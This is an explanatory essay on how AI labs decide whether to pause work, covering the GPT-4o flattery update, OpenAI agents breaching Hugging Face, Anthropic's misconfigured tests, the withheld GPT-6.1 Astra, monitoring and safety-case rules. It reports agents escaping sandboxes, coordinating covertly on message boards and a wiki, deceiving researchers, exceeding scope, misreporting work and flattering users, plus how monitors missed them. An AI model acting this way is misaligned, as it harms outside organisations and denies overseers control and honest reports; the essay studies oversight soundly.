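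The automated tests looked good and users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, although none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems, but the release process included no test for it.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update solely because of testers' subjective impressions. It released the update because users in a trial had responded well, and a week later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) argued in a blog post that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

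The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the trial also measured what users liked. A model that flatters people is likely to do well in such a trial because it flatters them, so a good result couldn't rule out flattery.

Suppose, with invented figures, that staff initially see a 10% chance that the update has a serious behavioural fault. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty versions and 20% of sound ones, so their unease should raise the estimate to 25%. If users approve of flattering versions as often as sound ones, their approval should not change that estimate. But if staff wrongly believe that users approve of 80% of sound versions and only 30% of faulty ones, they will lower their estimate to 11% when users approve.

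OpenAI could have kept the old version while the testers worked out what bothered them, or written a quick test for flattery. It could also have released the update's changes one at a time, since its early assessment was that they had caused the problem in combination. Any of these would have delayed the improvements. A release could do a lot of harm because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision over a week, it would affect 5,000 people.

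The best argument for going ahead was that OpenAI could reverse the update. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in general use for only a few days, but the reversal couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

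OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o resembles the Challenger teleconference in one respect, because people with a vague but justified worry had no numbers to counter figures that looked reassuring. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff were in a hurry. They had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which isn't obviously too fast. A rested team with plenty of time could have made the same mistake about what user ratings measure.

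OpenAI doesn't name the people who made the decision. It also doesn't say how many testers felt uneasy, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they had felt uneasy about every previous update too, ignoring them would have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Different groups of OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in late May, late June and early July 2026, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

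In late May, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had sometimes reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's summary of its investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), doesn't identify the team or anyone the team told.

On-call staff traced the 27 June alert to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they found that agents were using a message board to move through the network. They could have stopped the evaluation while somebody investigated further, but advised that this wasn't necessary.

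Their advice had some merit. An evaluation of hacking skills is supposed to produce hacking, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Stopping at every sign of an attack would end many tests unnecessarily. The more important question was whether the agents had gone beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI doesn't say what the on-call staff believed about that, or what instructions they had for deciding.

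On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked an internal server offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the server down, kept a copy of its data, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations with a rebuilt server. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

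The decision to resume is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June, because by then staff knew about a serious compromise. They seem to have treated it mainly as a flaw in one piece of software. Fixing the flaw removed one opportunity but didn't change how the agents behaved when they found another. OpenAI says staff did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for containing the models.

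They could have left the evaluations off until someone worked out what the agents had been doing and why. They could also have added monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI says that its monitoring system, as of August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. By then, staff had begun improving the monitors using what they learned from the incident, so the monitors available in early July might have done worse.

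Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. Investigators could still have searched their saved data for the messages, but staff who checked the new server would have found nothing unusual at first.

OpenAI was slow to discover its agents' link to the breach, even after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert led staff to stop the evaluations, and on 20 July they found credentials that linked their agents to the attack. By then, a week had passed since the breach, as Fortune (2026) noted in August.

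### Why nobody put the signs together

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about the message board. But a team had seen agents using it in late May, and the on-call staff had apparently linked it to the alert on 27 June. OpenAI wrote its account of that alert after the full investigation, so the on-call staff may have understood the activity less clearly at the time.

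Suppose, for illustration, that there is initially a 1% chance that agents are out of control, and that each of three signs is four times as likely if they are. One sign raises the chance to about 4%, two raise it to 14% and all three raise it to 39%. In the earlier launch example, pressure raised an engineer's threshold for pausing from 2% to 17%. At 17%, three people who each knew of one sign would all carry on, while someone who knew of all three would pause. At 2%, any of them would pause. Either better communication or the lower threshold would therefore have been enough to cause a pause. The three signs at OpenAI were related, so together they would have been weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

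Fear of speaking up is a possible explanation, but some evidence counts against it. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that OpenAI staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the company dismissed Korbak and colleagues in the autumn. They were criticising OpenAI at the time, so they had little reason to flatter it. But they worked on safety, and staff in other jobs may have felt less free to speak up.

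Normalisation of deviance also only partly fits. The on-call staff may have come to accept such behaviour by 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July compromise seem not to have known enough about the earlier signs to get used to them.

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it said they "should have". Only the summary's wording implies that staff ought to have responded earlier. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests that the rules were unclear before.

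Some staff may have had another warning. In September, Fortune (2026) described outside research on OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki to communicate. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the site. The researchers inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down, but OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the episode. If the researchers are right, the company had seen agents communicating outside their permitted channels in at least one more setting. The timing of the visits is only indirect evidence, though, and doesn't show what the visitors told their managers.

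There is no independent account of these human decisions. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, but their report focuses on how the agents behaved. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its own staff detected and responded to the early signs.

### Whether pressure to ship played a part

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach to the models' behaviour, the lack of safeguards in its evaluations and weaknesses in how staff responded to warnings. In interviews WIRED published in August 2026, unnamed staff blamed pressure to ship. According to Bot Mutiny, David Robinson, speaking on the record, blamed the company's reliance on trial and error and pointed to the breach in his resignation essay.

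The closest thing to documentary evidence is in The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published about a month after OpenAI's report. Months before the agents' attacks, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

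The emails are stronger evidence than interviews given after the breach, because the employees wrote them before they knew what would happen. The employees also warned about a gap that OpenAI later confirmed when it said its reasoning monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to the breach. The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but may not have seen the executives' reply.

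The link between release deadlines and the breach is uncertain. The model responsible for most of the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date of its own. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, so a deadline could have affected its tests more directly. The New York Times doesn't name the models that the executives wanted to release on time.

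It also does not connect the executives' reply with the advice of 27 June. The on-call staff may never have heard about the emails. If a deadline did matter, it may have mattered more in the spring, when managers chose to run the tests without extra monitoring. That choice left the on-call staff with less evidence for interpreting the alert than they might have had, which could have made a careful decision in June much harder.

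The employees who sent the emails did speak up, and managers heard them. Their case is therefore about how managers weighed a warning, rather than about silence. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the company's day-to-day decisions about security. The article doesn't say who replied to the emails. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in the article.)

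Outsiders who warned OpenAI about other weaknesses describe a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron reported that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His first reaction may have come from irritation, tiredness or a sincere objection to their methods, but it could make someone hesitate to report the next problem.

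Three of the events happened at weekends, and OpenAI hasn't said who was working. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday. Responders discovered the server's compromise on Sunday 5 July, the day after US Independence Day. The 19 July alert came on a Sunday at 5:03 am in California, and staff began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later. Many organisations have fewer people on duty at weekends, and someone woken by an alert at five may not think clearly. But the responders could have been in another time zone or on a normal shift, so the dates don't show that anyone was tired or that the team was too small.

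### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

A misconfigured test is a different kind of error from the on-call advice at OpenAI. Someone who sets up a test wrongly usually believes it is safe, so there may be no moment when anyone weighs a warning against the downsides of stopping. The important decisions may be whether to have a second person check the settings, whether to try reaching an outside system before starting the model, and how closely to watch the test while it runs.

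Fatigue is a more plausible cause of this kind of error than of the GPT-4o decision. Lost sleep harms simple attention more than reasoning, and a lapse in attention can easily cause a wrong setting. But rested people also make such slips, and one slip doesn't explain why a fault lasts. If the same wrong setting stayed in place from April to July, other people had many chances to notice it, which would suggest a lack of checks more than one engineer's fatigue.

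To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know who set up the tests and on what schedule, whether anyone else reviewed the settings, and when staff first saw signs that a model had reached a real organisation. The timing of those signs matters most for judging decision quality. If nobody saw any until July, Anthropic's main failure was in how it designed and monitored the tests, but if somebody saw them in April, its failure would look much more like OpenAI's.

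In September, Anthropic reported another case in which a version of its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the company also admitted that its models had been willing to do harm when narrowly focused on completing a task. Misconfiguration is therefore only part of the explanation, because a well-behaved model would do little harm in a badly configured test. A model that is willing to cause harm could also exploit the next mistake. Much the same problem caused OpenAI's restart on 7 July to go wrong, since staff had repaired the server but the models were no more cautious.

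The number of incidents a lab reports is a poor measure of how well its staff make decisions, because a lab that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Google and Meta have also disclosed that models escaped their testing environments, according to The New York Times, and OpenAI found several cases of unauthorised internet access only when it reviewed old records. Deciding to search is a high-stakes technical judgement, and commercial pressure gives managers a reason to avoid it.

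### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. OpenAI had expected the model to handle tasks without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

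OpenAI described the problem more mildly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. In that statement, OpenAI didn't give test scores or name the person who made the decision. The New York Times reported that researchers at the company had raised the concerns, so managers appear to have acted on an internal warning.

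OpenAI could have released the model on time with tighter limits on what it could do, or given it first to a small group of partners, as it had with GPT-5.6. Instead, it dropped this version and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

The decision shows that a lab under heavy commercial pressure can hold back a model. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic, which was preparing to list on the stock market, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out only days before that listing. Of the decisions described here, this is also the only one where the model had a known launch date, and OpenAI let the date pass. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of the company pacing its releases and acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow them down.

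Delaying its strongest new model probably cost OpenAI less than it might have, because it had other capable models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it says can match GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, the unit of text by which it charges. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra reached the higher of the company's two danger levels for cybersecurity.

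OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within a task's scope and be honest about its limitations. This suggests that staff were looking for the same faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But a comparison with an older model doesn't show that the new one is good enough.

The safety results for GPT-6.2 Astra make it harder to tell how firm OpenAI's standard was. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the earlier released model, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra. Or OpenAI may have accepted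 a smaller version of the same fault after waiting two months.

The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. The blogger argues that merely matching the old model's scores is a regression, because tests become more misleading as models become more capable.

Timing may partly explain the decision. It came two months after OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and soon after it had paused training because a model had got past new safeguards. Another failure would have damaged the company far more than it would have a year earlier. Under the rule for pausing, the threshold is lower when missing a problem would do more harm, and this time much of that harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself. Managers with the same evidence might be less cautious if public attention faded.

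Researchers had just seen ignored warnings lead to a crisis, so they may also have been more willing to press their concerns, and managers may have been more willing to listen. Nobody has published enough about the internal discussions to distinguish these effects from a lasting change in how OpenAI weighs risk.

The documented cases also can't show how often labs get these decisions right, because people usually notice when a lab releases a faulty model but may never hear about one it quietly abandoned.

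Companies don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it has done, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, so caution at least partly served commercial interest in that case. The two conflicted with the GPT-4o update, which users liked because it flattered them. If a few testers' unease led a lab to hold back a model that customers already preferred, that would be much stronger evidence that a lab can put caution ahead of sales.

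## Who may stop work, and what happens by default

Engineers often cannot tell quickly whether a warning about an AI model is serious, and somebody has to decide whether work continues in the meantime. Two labs with the same test results and the same fear of harm can decide differently, one stopping and the other continuing, because their rules for unclear cases differ.

### Who has to prove what

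Under the rule "continue unless danger is shown", a lab keeps working until someone produces convincing evidence of danger. Under "pause unless safety is shown", it waits for convincing evidence that the work is safe enough. The two rules lead to different actions only when the evidence is unclear, which is common with a new model.

In the earlier example of a model that might wrongly delete files, a team with 1,000 clean runs would release the model under the first rule, because the team has no evidence of danger. The second rule would require about 2,000 more clean runs, because a model with the fault could easily pass the first 1,000.

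The rules also give people different incentives to look for evidence. Under the first rule, a team that runs no tests will never find a reason to stop, and anyone who is worried has to find the time and computing power to prove there is a problem. Under the second, the people who want to launch have to run the tests.

A lab that pauses work by default has to decide in advance how much evidence of safety is enough to resume, because nobody can prove that a model is completely safe. Otherwise a cautious reviewer can keep asking for more tests, and a manager in a hurry can say at any point that there have been enough.

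A lab can set different defaults for different kinds of work. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and prompt the user to review what the model has been doing. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of one person's time. Stopping a large training run can leave thousands of processors idle, so pausing by default is much harder to keep to.

### Who can stop work, and who can overrule them

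Stop authority is the recognised power to halt work without first getting approval from the people responsible for its schedule. It is worth little if a manager can quietly overrule it or if using it damages a person's career.

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would set the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant exceptions to the requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Before Challenger, by contrast, the manager of the booster project had waived the constraint on launches.

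NASA gave its engineering and safety chiefs a separate line of authority, but its administrator could still overrule them. In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery's safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, but it was clear who had objected, why, and who had taken responsibility for the launch.

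Many oil and construction companies give every worker the power to stop unsafe work, but airlines have better figures on how often people use it. A pilot who is too fast, too high or not properly set up shortly before landing should climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. Many airlines let either pilot call for a go-around and promise not to punish pilots for doing so. Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots went around in only about 3% of the approaches where their airline's rules required it.

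Most of the other approaches end in a safe landing, so experience probably leads pilots to think the rule is too strict. They may sometimes be right, because a go-around has dangers too. According to the Foundation, about one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome. Still, the 3% figure suggests that a written duty to stop, even with no penalty for stopping, can have little effect when carrying on usually turns out fine.

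### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced a default pause for some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and written reasoning.

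If these investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Since the company also allows up to 30 minutes for sending the alert, an agent could keep going for about an hour.

The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

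This rule might have changed the on-call staff's advice of 27 June 2026. They had confirmed that the activity was real, but they could still have called the alert a false alarm because it came from a hacking test. OpenAI said in its technical report that it was developing severity triggers for such cases, alongside its promised rules on who can stop and restart work. The triggers would specify how to respond to particular behaviours, such as unauthorised coordination between agents. Paged staff could already end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI was building software to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page.

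A pause by default will stop some work unnecessarily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab gets 20 top-priority alerts a week and one of them is real. Within 30 minutes, staff can rule out 15 of the 19 false alarms and, half the time, confirm the real one. That leaves an average of 4 false alarms and 0.5 real alerts unresolved each week, so an unresolved alert has about an 11% chance of being real. An engineer whose threshold for pausing had risen to 17% under pressure to launch, as in the earlier example, would let the run continue, but the 30-minute rule requires a pause.

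The rule would also cause four needless pauses a week. If each lasted six hours, the lab would lose a day of work out of every seven. There would be eight needless pauses for each extra danger caught, so the rule is worth having only if a missed danger is more than eight times as bad as a needless pause.

OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts it gets or how many are false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers, and says that its wider security changes have been very costly and have delayed research. Those delays give staff a reason to call an unclear alert false. The rule also has no effect until a monitor detects a problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found does not always reflect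 the model's aims accurately.

### The run that took hours to stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run stopped about two and a half hours after that.

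If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run within about 48 minutes of the query unless they showed the alert was false. Detection was fast and the alert reached a person almost at once, so neither explains the delay. OpenAI's investigation found that an expected automatic stop had not happened, which caused confusion. Staff may have thought the software had already stopped the run, or that stopping it was no longer their job, but Exame doesn't report what they believed.

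OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system had rated some of these cases as less severe than it should have. In some alerts, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was wrongly taken as a sign that it hadn't got out, though an agent can reach an outside website and find nothing useful there. A strict rule for handling severe alerts can't help if an earlier mistake makes the alert look minor.

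OpenAI paused all tool-using work on its most capable models and restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days. According to Exame, the company itself judged the new protections sufficient. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh doesn't say how serious they were, so it is unclear whether they would have justified a longer pause.

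### Safety cases

The 30-minute rule applies after something has gone wrong. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to start work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

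A good safety case states what has to be true for the work to be safe. According to a company report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI's case for the September training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false. Because it was written down, staff could see that the argument for continuing had failed. Otherwise, they might have argued for days about whether one query to a chatbot mattered.

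Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes guidelines under which a team writes a safety case for a training run. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The lab should have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the case. Training should also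 pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

A veto is stronger than the powers some reviewers had before. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee. Leaders can reject the group's recommendations.

Giving several people a veto also produces more false alarms. Suppose each of three reviewers would block 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones. If they judged independently, together they would block 94% of the unsafe runs but also 27% of the safe ones. In practice they would read the same documents, so both figures would probably be lower. These reviewers are also less independent than the Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to be, since a head of research is likely to care about the schedule.

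Under the guidelines, the senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports. That should make leaders more careful before a run starts. But once it is under way, a leader who expects a lower review for an incident has a reason to understate it.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. They looked for evidence to support that assumption. A dissent report is meant to prevent this, and it can if the person writing it has the time and knowledge to find the weak points.

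OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether they would be enough but thought full implementation would be a huge improvement. In November, OpenAI said it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. It also said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

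### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic's best-known rule about stopping work appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, which committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Other labs adopted similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient.

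Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic says that if it faced a significant risk of catastrophe, it would delay development for as long as it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. It no longer promises to delay if rivals are close behind.

Anthropic's main reason is that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests often can't clearly show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that governments have been slow to act, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

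The point about unclear tests is partly a complaint about false alarms. Under the old policy, a lab that couldn't rule out a danger might have had to stop for months over a harmless model. The point about rivals resembles the earlier calculation, in which engineers needed much stronger evidence to pause if they thought a competitor would probably cause the same harm.

Both arguments are reasonable for a single lab, but they are worrying if every lab accepts them. If three labs are level and each will pause only when it is ahead, none will pause, even if all three would rather stop. Outsiders also can't easily check a lab's judgement of its own lead, and the people who make that judgement benefit from continuing. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and its plans for reducing them. These reports could help outsiders argue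 for a pause, but they don't give anyone the power to order one.

Anthropic's change and OpenAI's 30-minute rule are about different decisions, so a lab can be quick to stop a run for an afternoon and still refuse to fall behind its competitors for a year.

### Checklists, pre-mortems and second reviews

Even with a strict rule, someone has to judge whether an alert is false or a safety case is convincing. Structured aids may help, and the evidence is strongest for checklists. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013), 17 operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest. The teams missed 6% of the key steps in emergencies randomly assigned to have checklists and 23% in the rest.

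The evidence from real operations is less consistent. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where checklists had become compulsory, and found that the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. Both studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected the results. Staff who have to use a checklist may also tick the boxes without doing the checks.

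Checklists suit the first half-hour after an alert, when a responder may be tired and some steps are the same every time. For example, the responder could check whether the agent sent anything outside its permitted environment, regardless of the response it got. This would guard against the mistake OpenAI found in September. Checklists are less useful for new dangers, because nobody will have written items for them.

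The case for pre-mortems, which start by imagining that a plan has failed, rests mainly on plausibility. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence more than methods such as listing the plan's strengths and weaknesses did. Lower confidence is useful if a team is too sure of itself, but the experiment didn't test whether it led to better decisions. A pre-mortem takes perhaps an hour, so a lab could reasonably try one before a release without waiting for stronger evidence.

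A second review's value depends heavily on whether it is independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital that required two nurses to check certain doses. The second nurse worked out the answer without first hearing the first nurse's in only about 1% of those cases. The required double checks weren't associated with fewer errors. Similarly, an engineer who reads a colleague's message saying "probably a false alarm, can you confirm?" is likely to look for reasons to agree. The colleague could instead send the raw records and ask what they show.

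When a lab needs someone to write a dissent report, it might do better to choose a person who already has doubts about the run than someone who is simply available. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that groups had more original ideas when one member really disagreed than when a member had been told to argue the opposing view.

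## Assessing working conditions

A rule that lets staff stop a dangerous run won't help if they are too overloaded to notice the danger or too frightened to use it. Other industries look for such problems with questionnaires, interviews, site visits and records. AI labs could use the same methods, but no lab appears to have published results from any of the main questionnaires. The evidence on how well these methods work comes from factories, hospitals, refineries and nuclear plants.

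### What the main questionnaires ask

Edmondson's psychological-safety scale asks team members to rate the accuracy of seven statements about their team from 1 to 7. One is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Agreeing with this statement indicates low psychological safety, so the scorer reverses the rating, turning a 6 into a 2. The team's score is the average over all statements and members. An average means little if the members disagree, so Edmondson checked that people on the same team gave more similar answers than people on different teams. The research on psychological safety found that teams with higher scores tend to share and learn more, but they may still be exhausted or understaffed.

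Safety-climate surveys cover managers as well as colleagues. The widely used *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire* (Kines and colleagues, 2011) has 50 statements in seven groups. One is about whether managers encourage people to follow the safety rules even when the schedule is tight. People answer on a four-point scale, and each group of statements gets its own average. The questionnaire is about injuries at work, so an AI lab would have to rewrite it to cover dangerous models, and the new version would need testing before anyone could assume it predicted anything.

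The Maslach Burnout Inventory measures how often people have certain feelings about their work, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). One item in the version for general use is "I feel used up at the end of the workday." It has separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of being effective at work. There is no agreed cutoff for burnout, so researchers have set their own. *Prevalence of Burnout Among Physicians* (Rotenstein et al., 2018) found at least 142 definitions in 182 studies, and estimates of how many doctors had burnout ranged from 0% to 80.5%. If a lab announced that 20% of its staff were burnt out, outsiders would need to know which definition it had used. However, a review of studies that followed workers over time found that burnout predicted later absence from work and disability pensions, among other outcomes (Salvagioni et al., 2017).

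The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire measures possible causes of burnout, which a burnout score doesn't identify. These include workload, pace, unclear roles and lack of influence. One workload question is "Do you get behind with your work?" Most questions have five possible answers, scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and each topic gets its own average. A high score is bad for workload but good for influence, so a total across all topics would be meaningless. Rugulies, Aust and Pejtersen (2010) compared answers from workers in Denmark with official records and found that some of the scales predicted sickness absence of three weeks or more. Whether the scales also predict poor technical decisions is unknown.

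The NASA Task Load Index measures the load of a single task. Soon after finishing it, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. The question on time pressure is "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" In the original version, they also choose which item in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the load. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it.

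Suppose an engineer who has just dealt with a security alert gives these ratings and weights:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 |

The plain average of the ratings is 57.5. The weighted average is about 75, because the low physical demand of desk work no longer lowers the score. Many researchers skip the weights to save time, so a score of 57.5 in one study may reflect the same experience as a score of 75 in another.

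A lab could use the index to compare alerts at night with alerts during the day, or one monitoring tool with another. It is less useful for predicting mistakes, because a higher workload rating does not always mean worse performance. As Yeh and Wickens (1988) explained in *Dissociation of Performance and Subjective Measures of Workload*, someone who tries harder may perform better and also find the task more demanding.

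### Safety climate and accidents

Of these instruments, safety-climate surveys have the most evidence linking them to accidents. But as with burnout and medical errors, interpreting the link requires knowing whether the low scores or the accidents came first, because an accident can lower workers' opinion of management.

In *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance*, Clarke (2006) pooled studies that counted accidents before a safety climate survey with studies that counted them afterwards. Only the studies that counted accidents after the survey showed a link between safety climate and accidents consistent enough to expect in other workplaces.

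A later analysis, *Safety climate and injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), is less favourable to the surveys. It found that injuries predicted later survey results slightly better than survey results predicted later injuries. The correlation was −0.29 between injuries and an organisation's later safety climate, and −0.24 between safety climate and later injuries. (A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.)

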